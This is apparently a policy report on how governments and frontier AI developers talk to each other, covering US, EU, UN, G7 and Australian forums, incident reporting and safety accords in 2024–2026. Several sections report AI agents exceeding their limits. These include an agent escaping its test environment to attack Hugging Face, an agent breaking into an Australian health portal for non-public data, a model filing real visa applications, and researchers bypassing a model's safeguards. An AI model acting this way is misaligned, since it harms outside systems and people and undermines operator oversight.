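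Platforms sometimes remove content by mistake. In 2025, German platforms removed 10,562 items through their own preventive measures under the law. Users complained about 42 of these removals, and the platforms restored seven items. FRA also reports that moderation by authorities and platforms can disproportionately affect Muslims and Arabic speakers, while far-right content often gets less scrutiny. None of these users had a representative at the forum. The Commission promised to involve civil society and set aside 10 million euros for it, but the money was for groups that produce messages against extremism, not for oversight of the forum.

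Secrecy is easier to defend in the American case, because publishing a water system's weaknesses helps attackers, while publishing referral criteria mostly shows users what they may not post. When DHS exempted CIPAC from the open-meetings law, the press-freedom group RCFP noted the department's assurances about transparency in *DHS Will Exclude CII Advisory Panel from Open Meetings Law* (2006), and recalled the protests over the department's earlier decision to keep companies' submissions from the public.

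American critics have also worried about influence in the other direction, saying that industry had too much say in the security council of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the telephone companies. In 2021 the commission responded by making CISA a co-chair and appointing more public-interest members than the council had ever had, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cybersecurity Agency Tapped to Co-Chair FCC 5G Security Council* (2021). A closed forum can do the same without opening its meetings to everyone, as long as the new members can see the same papers as the companies.

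## The United States and its AI developers, 2024 to 2026

The Department of Homeland Security, which ran CIPAC, also created a board in 2024 whose members included the chief executives of several frontier AI developers. The board lasted nine months. By the summer of 2026, the government had blacklisted one of those developers and forced it to switch off its newest models. Officials had also begun to set up regular talks with the industry again. Companies have a smaller role in these talks than they had on the board, because they now meet a task force of officials, but the talks cover more dangerous subjects, including break-ins by the companies' own models.

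### Nine months of a homeland security board

In an October 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden directed the secretary of homeland security to create the AI Safety and Security Board. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas named 22 members in April 2024 and chaired the board. The members included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Mayorkas also chose the heads of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, several civil rights leaders and the governor of Maryland. He deliberately left out social media companies, so Meta had no seat, although it trains large models.

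The board advised the secretary, infrastructure operators and the public on the safe use of AI in systems such as power grids and pipelines. Biden's order directed the secretary to create it under the same section of the Homeland Security Act that the department had used to exempt CIPAC from the open-meeting rules.

The board produced one document, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, which the department published in November 2024, nine days after the presidential election. The framework was voluntary and divided the work of keeping AI safe among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. Developers, for example, would test their models for dangerous capabilities and support outside assessments of the models that posed the greatest risk to infrastructure.

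President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees the same day. The board had already stopped working when Noem abolished it along with CIPAC in March. It ended because it depended on one president's order, whereas presidents of both parties have renewed NSTAC for four decades. No member had quit, and nobody had tried to give the board more power or a different agenda. The board's record is too short to show whether it reduced mistrust, and the framework shows only that the members could agree on voluntary responsibilities.

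### The blacklist and the shutdown

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's two limits on how the military could use Claude led to the blacklisting of March 2026 and the conflicting court rulings. Anthropic and the Pentagon had no regular meeting where they could have discussed the issue before it led to an ultimatum. The homeland security board would hardly have served that purpose, because military contracts were not on its agenda.

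The next clash involved a different department and developed within days. In June, shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, researchers at Amazon got around one of Fable 5's safeguards, according to TechCentral. Anthropic said they had only asked the model to read a codebase and fix its flaws. The model found vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. Anthropic disputed that this was serious and showed that less capable models from its rivals could do the same.

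On a Friday night in mid-June, the Commerce Department, under Secretary Howard Lutnick, used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models. Anthropic switched off both for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality overnight. They stayed offline for more than two weeks. Anthropic said the negotiations had no rules, protocol or playbook. It added cybersecurity safeguards during the talks, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). The department lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned gradually.

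Reports disagree about what provoked the order. The department cited national security concerns linked to the bypass, according to ChinaTechNews' *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). Another account attributes the order to Anthropic's refusal to give the government full access to the models. The known details of the outcome fit the department's account better, since new safeguards would address a bypass but not a demand for access. Still, a ban on foreigners is an odd remedy for a flaw that Americans could exploit just as easily. Export controls may have been the fastest power available. Because the letter is unpublished, outsiders cannot settle the question, and other developers cannot be sure which mistake to avoid.

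OpenAI was more cautious with its next models, the GPT-5.6 family. Under pressure from the administration, it first limited them to selected partners. It planned the public release for July 9, after what it described as a green light from the government. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, but did not say what they were. He approved of such reviews as long as they were "understandable, fair and quick".

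OpenAI waited for approval although no law required it to. It had seen what could happen to a company that released first, so its waiting is weak evidence of trust. It is better evidence that officials can achieve a lot by talking to a company that knows what they might do next. German police likewise achieved a lot with requests to platforms once they could also issue orders.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that the export-control order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any company that becomes inconvenient, according to TechCentral.

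### Thirty days before release

Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, before the shutdown. According to ChinaTechNews, the administration was reacting to the earlier Mythos model, which could expose weaknesses in the systems of banks, governments and hospitals. The order gave officials until August 1 to design a voluntary framework for reviewing such models. The government's planned procedure for talking to developers was therefore not yet working when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic.

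The order directs officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model it is still building will qualify. If the model will qualify, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The developer and the government choose those partners together. Some would be operators of critical infrastructure, who could use the time to repair their systems.

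The administration ruled out mandatory licensing and settled for 30 days instead of 90, which suggests it wanted to see new models without formally approving them, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

Classifying the tests may make the scheme harder to trust. Officials can share their assessments with developers where they think it appropriate, but a company could learn that its model has crossed the threshold without learning how officials measured it. The company would then have trouble telling whether the judgment was honest or a pretext.

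On August 4, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies went to the White House to discuss the new system. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the aim was to end confusion about how the government would regulate frontier models. But the administration did not publish the rules, which made smaller developers unhappy. The Standing Consultative Commission also worked in private, but both of its members had the same rulebook. A small developer that did not attend the August meeting cannot know what officials will expect of it, while its largest competitors can.

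### Four promises on one page

Over the summer, an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed more break-ins, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only because independent researchers had found them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

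Trump invited technology executives to lunch on September 29. That day he also ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". He signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the same day with representatives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

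The Accord is one page long. In it the companies made four commitments, which NDTV Profit (2026) lists:

1. Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team will make sure that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor will assess them.
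4. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

The results stay inside the company, since even the outside auditor's findings go to the company's board. NDTV Profit also points out that the Accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

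Signing required little of the companies. Some already did part of what they promised, as the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) notes, and many had made voluntary safety commitments to Biden in 2023. In Kydd's terms this is a weak signal, because a company that intended to hide its accidents could have signed just as easily. The accord's text mentions that it may make sense "over time" to turn the commitments into law, and a company that expected such a law might have signed to influence it.

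The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This could create antitrust problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination between the companies to slow AI development. Officials could help by attending, but their presence alone does not make an agreement between competitors legal.

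### A task force without developers

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a social media post. Four people in the technology industry told Politico that the administration had not widely informed companies beforehand, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. His three vice chairs are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The four report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the members include Vice President JD Vance, Hegseth and Bessent, and that Sacks and former Secretary of State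 Condoleezza Rice give outside advice.

No developer is a member of the Force, but it consults AI companies, along with consumers, religious organizations, public interest groups and infrastructure operators. In 2024 Altman and Amodei sat on a board that wrote its own recommendations, whereas now they can argue their case but officials decide what goes into the report. Leaving companies out of the membership may help the Force avoid the open-meeting rules of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, though regular meetings with the Accord's six signatories could still fall under them.

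The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on October 15. It must report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days of that date, by February 12, 2027. According to N1, its tasks under the charter also include considering threats to civil liberties and the effects of too much regulation. Wiles can extend the Force's term or transfer its functions to an agency.

At that meeting, the members asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". They also divided up other work. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the Accord, and that Michael is building a system that developers will use to report incidents. The members did not discuss new laws or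 rules.

The laboratory experiments suggest that talks work better when the participants can commit their organizations, and few officials can commit the government as well as those chosen for the Force. But they are also the officials best able to punish a company whose executives are candid with them. Michael wrote the memo that justified Anthropic's designation, and he will now receive the company's reports of accidents. Hegseth signed the designation. Ferguson's agency can sue the companies, and within days of the Accord it laid the groundwork for legal action over the safety of their products, according to a Bloomberg report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk.

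### From warning to leniency

The Force faced its first test before it had met. Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed one incomplete visa application in May and 19 in August. The State Department processed none of them, and its systems were not compromised. Anthropic told the department about the episode on October 8 and published a report on several such incidents the next day.

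The Force responded that developers had to disclose incidents and repair the damage as a matter of national security. It called this an obligation but named no penalties, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The Force's leaders then warned the companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

Some pressure was understandable, because Anthropic reported the first application about five months after its model filed it. But the company reported it voluntarily, and the first thing other developers saw afterward was a threat. If developers face the same threat whether or not they report, they may prefer to stay silent and hope nobody notices.

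The obligation also has little legal backing. No federal statute requires AI developers to report safety incidents, and the Force is not a regulator, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*. Some states have passed reporting laws, but the Accord does not require companies to notify regulators.

On October 16, federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. The practices define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that get around its operator's limits, with a separate category for near misses. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* points out that "uninstructed" excludes anything an attacker told the agent to do. The visa applications would probably count as an incident, but the bypass of Fable 5 would not, because the model did what the researchers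 asked. Michael's reporting system would also cover bypasses, so a company could face two different definitions of what to report.

Even so, a common definition has some value. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if people work from a shared factual record. The Soviet and American commissioners did something similar in 1978, when they defined what it meant to test a radar "in an ABM mode".

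The Force changed its approach in November. At a closed meeting on the 12th, officials recommended that agencies limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for the next 12 months, with a possible extension. Shorouk, drawing on Bloomberg, describes this as a shift from threats toward incentives to get AI companies to report serious incidents. CNA's report of the meeting mentions legal protection only for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, so it is unclear how much the protection would cover AI developers.

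If it does reach them, it addresses the right problem. A company that reports an accident is harmed less by misplaced trust if it is protected from liability, and the oil and gas companies that withheld their findings after CIPAC closed were waiting for something similar. But the Force can only recommend leniency to federal agencies and cannot stop state attorneys general or private plaintiffs from suing. A company deciding today whether to report an accident has to consider lawsuits that may come after the 12 months end.

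### Dates for the promises

On December 3, members of the Force met the Accord's six signatories and agreed on dates for what the companies had promised in September. The table follows the White House statement as given in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
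| December 31, 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The commitments are still voluntary, but the dates make them easier to check. In October, nobody could have said whether a company was late in hiring an auditor. From January 1, reporters and members of Congress can ask each company for its auditor's name, and a company without one will stand out from its competitors. A four-month deadline served a similar purpose in 1976, when it made clear that the Soviets were late in dismantling 41 missile launchers, and they admitted it.

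In that case, American satellites could see whether the launchers were gone, but this arrangement has no comparable check. A company can hire an auditor by December 31 and give it little to examine, because the auditor has no deadline to finish. The controls will cover "critical areas", but the companies and the government have not fully defined these, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), which relays a report by Semafor. The companies promised only to "aim" at the date for the board meeting, in the White House wording quoted by CNA (2026). The Force's mandate expires less than two weeks after the January deadlines, so it may not be around to follow up.

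Existing laws could make the promises more binding. The FTC has long treated a company's false public promises as a deceptive practice, and its chairman attended the December meeting. Anthropic also filed in October to sell shares to the public, which exposes it to securities law if it misleads investors about its safety controls. Specific, dated promises are much easier to enforce under these laws than statements of principle. Enforcement might please the critics, but companies could respond by promising less next time.

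The auditors matter more than the dates because they could provide evidence of whether a company's claims are true. Kupor has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials can still verify the results and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He also said that the government would not just wait for companies to report that they had done their work. If the audits stay with the boards, officials will still rely on what executives choose to tell them. A company will find it hard to hide a bad result by staying silent if officials can see the audits and know which tests the auditors ran.

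### Dialogue, and powers outside it

Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that he expects "mechanisms developed in dialogue, just like there are in other industries". Officials want companies to take the lead in managing the risks and the government to respond under its existing powers. They also argue that slowing down would be dangerous because rivals would not. Kupor said there was no "magical kill switch" that would stop adversaries from advancing the technology. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that the Accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety.

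The Force has moved quickly. In the two months after Trump announced it, the companies moved from undated promises to a timetable, and officials who had made unspecified threats proposed legal protection. Bills in Congress to require incident reports have stalled, so for now there may be no realistic federal alternative to these talks.

Critics reply that the companies have made no binding commitments. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told the Associated Press that only liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much after the summer's break-ins. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said that Trump was not taking the dangers seriously.

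The critics are right about the Accord, but the government does have power over these companies. It blacklisted one of them in March and shut down that company's best models in June. Officials have not tied those powers to the Accord's four commitments, so a company could keep all four and still receive an export-control letter, or break all four and hear nothing. In the terms of Crawford and Sobel's model, developers report to a government that will make some decision but has not said how their reports will affect it. Publishing what would and would not lead to an export control might do more to encourage candor than another meeting.

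### Who tests the models

The government also needs a body that can check what developers tell it. The Commerce Department set up the U.S. AI Safety Institute to do this in 2023, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI became the first companies to sign agreements that let the institute test their models before and after release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, since the change of terminology in September 2026.

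The center is small for its task. Delo puts its annual budget at $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. A center this small cannot test everything and needs the companies to tell it where to look, so it depends on their trust more than a well-funded regulator would.

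In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), this raised concerns about the center's independence. The arrangement has some merit, since officials deciding whether to restrict a model should hear from the people who tested it, and in June the government may have relied on a flaw that another company had found. But test results are useful to the government and developers only if they don't depend on whether the White House likes the company. A court has already ruled that officials punished Anthropic for its criticism, so if its next model fails a test, the company will have reason to wonder whether the testers were free to pass it.

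Independence from the White House would solve only part of the problem, because the center is part of the Commerce Department. When developers show the center an unreleased model, they are showing it to the department that put Fable 5 under export controls about ten days after Trump signed an order promising a voluntary review.

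## International forums where governments meet AI developers

Unlike the United States, most governments have no domestic frontier developer to test or restrict. Since 2023 they have met foreign developers at a series of AI summits, at the UN and over lunch with the G7. The EU has also begun to regulate foreign developers, which makes it possible to compare what companies tell governments with and without the power to fine them.

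### From Bletchley Park to Delhi

Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the first day, the EU and 28 governments, including those of the United States and China, declared that the most capable models could cause serious or even catastrophic harm. On the second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, met the heads of the leading developers, since only those companies had the models. The group agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release.

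The agreement was voluntary, and companies were slow to act on it. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to a model before its release. By the end of that year, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI before release.

At the second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included firms from China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, to explain how it would stay below that level, and not to develop or release a model if it could not do so. Each also promised to publish a safety framework setting this out before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

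Outsiders could easily check whether companies had published a policy as promised, but could hardly check the promise to hold back a dangerous model. In 2025, METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs within about a week of the opening of the next summit, in Paris, which suggests that the summit served as a deadline.

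The count is a poor measure of the frameworks' worth, because each company sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. This was still true in November 2026, when a committee of the British House of Commons published a report on AI safety. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but it found that companies used different thresholds and decided for themselves whether they met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation for its work.

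The summits also have no procedure for complaints. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a safety document about it until several weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this. An American or Soviet commissioner with a similar complaint in the 1970s could have raised it privately at the next session and waited for an answer.

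The agenda changed in Paris, where the French organizers called the event the AI Action Summit and made safety part of one theme out of five. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France, and Vice President JD Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, but not the United States or Britain, signed a final statement that only noted the companies' earlier commitments. At the next summit, in Delhi in February 2026, developers promised to share anonymized data on how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Indian officials counted more than $250 billion in promised infrastructure investment.

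Neither of the Delhi promises would require a company to hold back a model, so the companies gave up less than they had in Seoul. The new agenda may have contributed, but the American government had also changed between Seoul and Paris, and the Trump administration had little interest in safety pledges. The companies might have refused to go further under any agenda.

The new agenda also suited many governments that have no developer of their own. An Indian official may care more about whether a model works in Hindi than about a threshold for biological risk. Almost 90 countries and organizations endorsed the Delhi declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. But under the new agenda, the summits stopped following up on the Seoul promises, so outsiders such as METR had to do it.

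Britain now wants to return to the original subject, AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 summit of November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. It would require developers to report incidents and let independent experts assess how they manage risks. The companies discussed similar measures with governments in 2023 and 2024, but this time governments would make the agreement.

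### Three meetings in one summer

In June and July 2026 governments met developers in three quite different settings. The table draws on the account by Tanner and colleagues.

| | G7 lunch at Évian | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | AI for Good Global Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits in it | G7 leaders and executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI, Salesforce and some startups | All 193 member states, with companies, researchers and civil society | About 44 heads of state, UN agency heads and company executives |
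| What it may do | Discuss | Discuss | Discuss and promote |
| Agenda | France chose regulation, networks and infrastructure | Four themes: opportunities, the AI divide, safety, and human rights and oversight | Its first priority is the 2.2 billion people who are still offline |
| In a crisis | No later meeting | No session until May 2027 | No known role |

The Évian summit opened on June 15, a few days after American export controls stopped the supply of Anthropic's models, so the other leaders had both Anthropic and the American government at the same summit. But Anthropic settled the matter in its own talks with Washington. Meanwhile, many governments that had joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, were asking for assurances, which no developer could give, that they would keep their access to American models.

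The G7 governments also discussed sharing information about incidents. They already had a voluntary framework for developers to report how they manage risks, which they had updated in May, but the leaders' declarations did not mention it. The day after the summit ended, an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health portal. OpenAI did not notice until August, so even a firm promise to share information about incidents would not have produced a warning before then.

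Governments of countries without frontier AI developers had a larger part in the UN's Global Dialogue. Diplomats from El Salvador and Estonia chaired it, after six months of consultations that drew more than 1,500 written submissions. The United States took part only at the working level and sent a White House adviser. At a discussion that the Brookings Institution helped to organize later that month, some participants called the Dialogue the first real chance for poorer countries to influence how the world governs AI, while others found it abstract. Developers attended but were not required to answer governments' questions.

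The UN's scientific panel on AI, which reports to the Dialogue, can at least work between sessions. It has a three-year term, and in September 2026 it published a brief on the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the panel treated the episode mainly as a fault in the models and neglected the company's poor oversight and its liability. They have a point, because a government that cannot inspect OpenAI needs to know whether the company was careless as well as how the model behaved. The panel's leaders had earlier declined to recommend any policies, saying this would politicize its evidence. Similar caution may explain the brief's focus, and it may be necessary if the United States, China and everyone else are to read the same account.

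Of the three, the AI for Good Global Commission gives companies the position most equal to that of governments. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda launched it on July 2 with Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunications agency. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft sit on it beside the leaders of countries such as Estonia, Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Singapore. It first met on July 8.

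Its agenda is easy to agree on. Governments want their citizens online and companies want customers, so neither side has much reason to mislead the other. Regular meetings might still help if a minister later needs to raise a more awkward issue and already knows an executive to call. But there is no sign yet that the members have discussed governments' worries about foreign models, such as break-ins by the companies' agents, or what they would do if Washington cut off access again.

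### An email to a public inbox

Australia's existing contacts with OpenAI proved to be of little use when one of the company's AI agents breached a government system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and texts. Early on June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

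OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, after searching through billions of past test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia on September 10, at an address the agency keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon. The news didn't reach the prime minister's office until the ninth day, so the government also lost some time.

The companies and the government were already talking at a much higher level. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman about a week before OpenAI sent the email. Altman's security team had known about the break-in for weeks, but it is unclear whether he knew. Either possibility is discouraging for a forum of senior people, because an executive may keep quiet about an accident or may never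 have heard of it. Chief executives can commit their companies, but a forum about accidents also needs the engineers who find them.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the break-in while in New York for the UN General Assembly, within a day of Altman's speech to the Security Council. In that speech, Altman called for strong global standards on AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Australia had just signed a statement with 21 other countries calling for global oversight. Albanese ordered a rapid review by several agencies, and the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations on November 10.

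Ministers said that day that OpenAI's disclosure had been inadequate. They published the review's recommendations but not its findings, which Albanese suggested was for national security reasons, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot see how the agencies divided the blame between the company and the government. Marles said a central recommendation was to engage with frontier companies, so the review still supported talks.

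The Australian government now plans a regulator that can impose "significant penalties" and a law that would require developers to notify it rapidly of incidents and let independent experts evaluate their models. Officials will also consider a new crime of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee went further and recommended placing independent experts inside the leading companies to report what they found. The committee also wanted Australia to use its land, electricity and market as leverage, despite having no frontier developer, by letting companies train models there only if its security agencies could see new models early.

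Legal protection for companies that report their own incidents is less settled. Australia already has "limited use" rules, which restrict how officials can use some of the information a company volunteers about a cyberattack. The review asked the government to explore similar protection for AI developers, including when they report near misses, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). But the ministers' announcement of the new duties did not mention such protection, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Without it, a company that reported an old break-in by its own agent could expose itself to prosecution under the new offense.

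OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. This committed them to little, because no one had yet drafted the law. They may also mean it, because a common deadline would spare an honest company the embarrassment of being the only one to report.

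### Talking to a regulator in Brussels

The EU already has the powers that Australia is planning. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Developers of the most capable models have the most serious duties, which include assessing and reducing large-scale risks and reporting serious incidents. The talks are about how to comply with an existing law, whereas the EU Internet Forum held talks for years before there was a law.

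Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading developers signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a safety framework much like the ones companies promised in Seoul. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, such as five days after a company learns that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach.

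The Commission's AI Office also runs a taskforce where the companies that signed the code discuss how to apply it and how the technology is changing. The taskforce is formally consultative because it cannot fine anyone or excuse a company from the law, but the office that runs it also enforces the Act. There is very little public evidence of what members tell each other or the officials. Press accounts of the summer's break-ins describe the Commission dealing with companies one at a time, and it is unclear whether the taskforce discussed the break-ins.

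On July 31, two days before the enforcement powers took effect, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about break-ins by their models before the news became public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Both companies had promised to send more information. One official added that the Commission might need to "follow up more formally".

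Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, convened the AI Act's panel of scientific experts on October 9. On the panel's advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which European organizations they had affected and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that each company received two requests and that the replies arrived on November 24.

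On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were studying the replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales, but it would risk a quarrel with President Trump, who has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. A developer that distrusts a foreign regulator can ask its own government for help, an option Europe's telephone and water companies did not have in disputes with their own ministers.

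The two sides also disagree about whether the Act applies. Some lawyers say it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that broke out were still in testing. A Commission official told reporters that the rules do not apply during tests but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, which he said happened with Hugging Face. The requests are therefore awkward to answer, because a company that lists the European organizations its model reached may also be supplying the facts that bring it under the law.

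### Do companies tell a regulator more?

OpenAI told the Commission about one break-in before it became public, and told Australia about another four weeks after recording it, through an inbox for the general public. The most obvious explanation for the difference is that the Commission was about to gain the power to fine OpenAI. Another is that the Commission had an office whose staff dealt with developers every week, while Services Australia is a benefits agency that had no reason to expect an email from an AI company. If the second explanation is right, a forum that gave each government a known contact at each developer could achieve much of what the threat of a fine does, and more cheaply. The break-ins also differed, in that OpenAI knew Hugging Face, the victim of the first, could have disclosed it.

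A single early briefing is also a low standard, because the Commission still had to ask in October how many incidents there had been. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a founder of the security company Mitiga writes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by their agents between July and October. His own tally is over 80, but this figure is uncertain because he sells protection against such incidents and does not publish his list. He also notes that one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that this went undetected for 72 days. Companies therefore leave some incidents unreported because they do not know about them, and a reporting deadline that starts when the company finds out cannot fix that.

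Under Crawford and Sobel's model, companies would grow more guarded as the Commission moves from briefings to proceedings, because honesty can now hurt them more. The Act partly offsets this by letting the Commission fine a company for a false or incomplete answer to a formal request. Officials may therefore get fewer volunteered warnings but more reliable replies. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether this has happened, because neither the July briefings nor the November replies are public. How quickly the two companies report their next incident to Brussels, once proceedings are open, will be much better evidence than anything from this summer.

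### Ten principles from a king

In September 2026 King Charles invited AI executives to Dumfries House, his residence in Scotland, to see whether they could agree on principles for AI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British organization that hosts discussions on international affairs, then led confidential talks. On December 4 the King presented the result at Buckingham Palace. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon helped write it, according to Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026).

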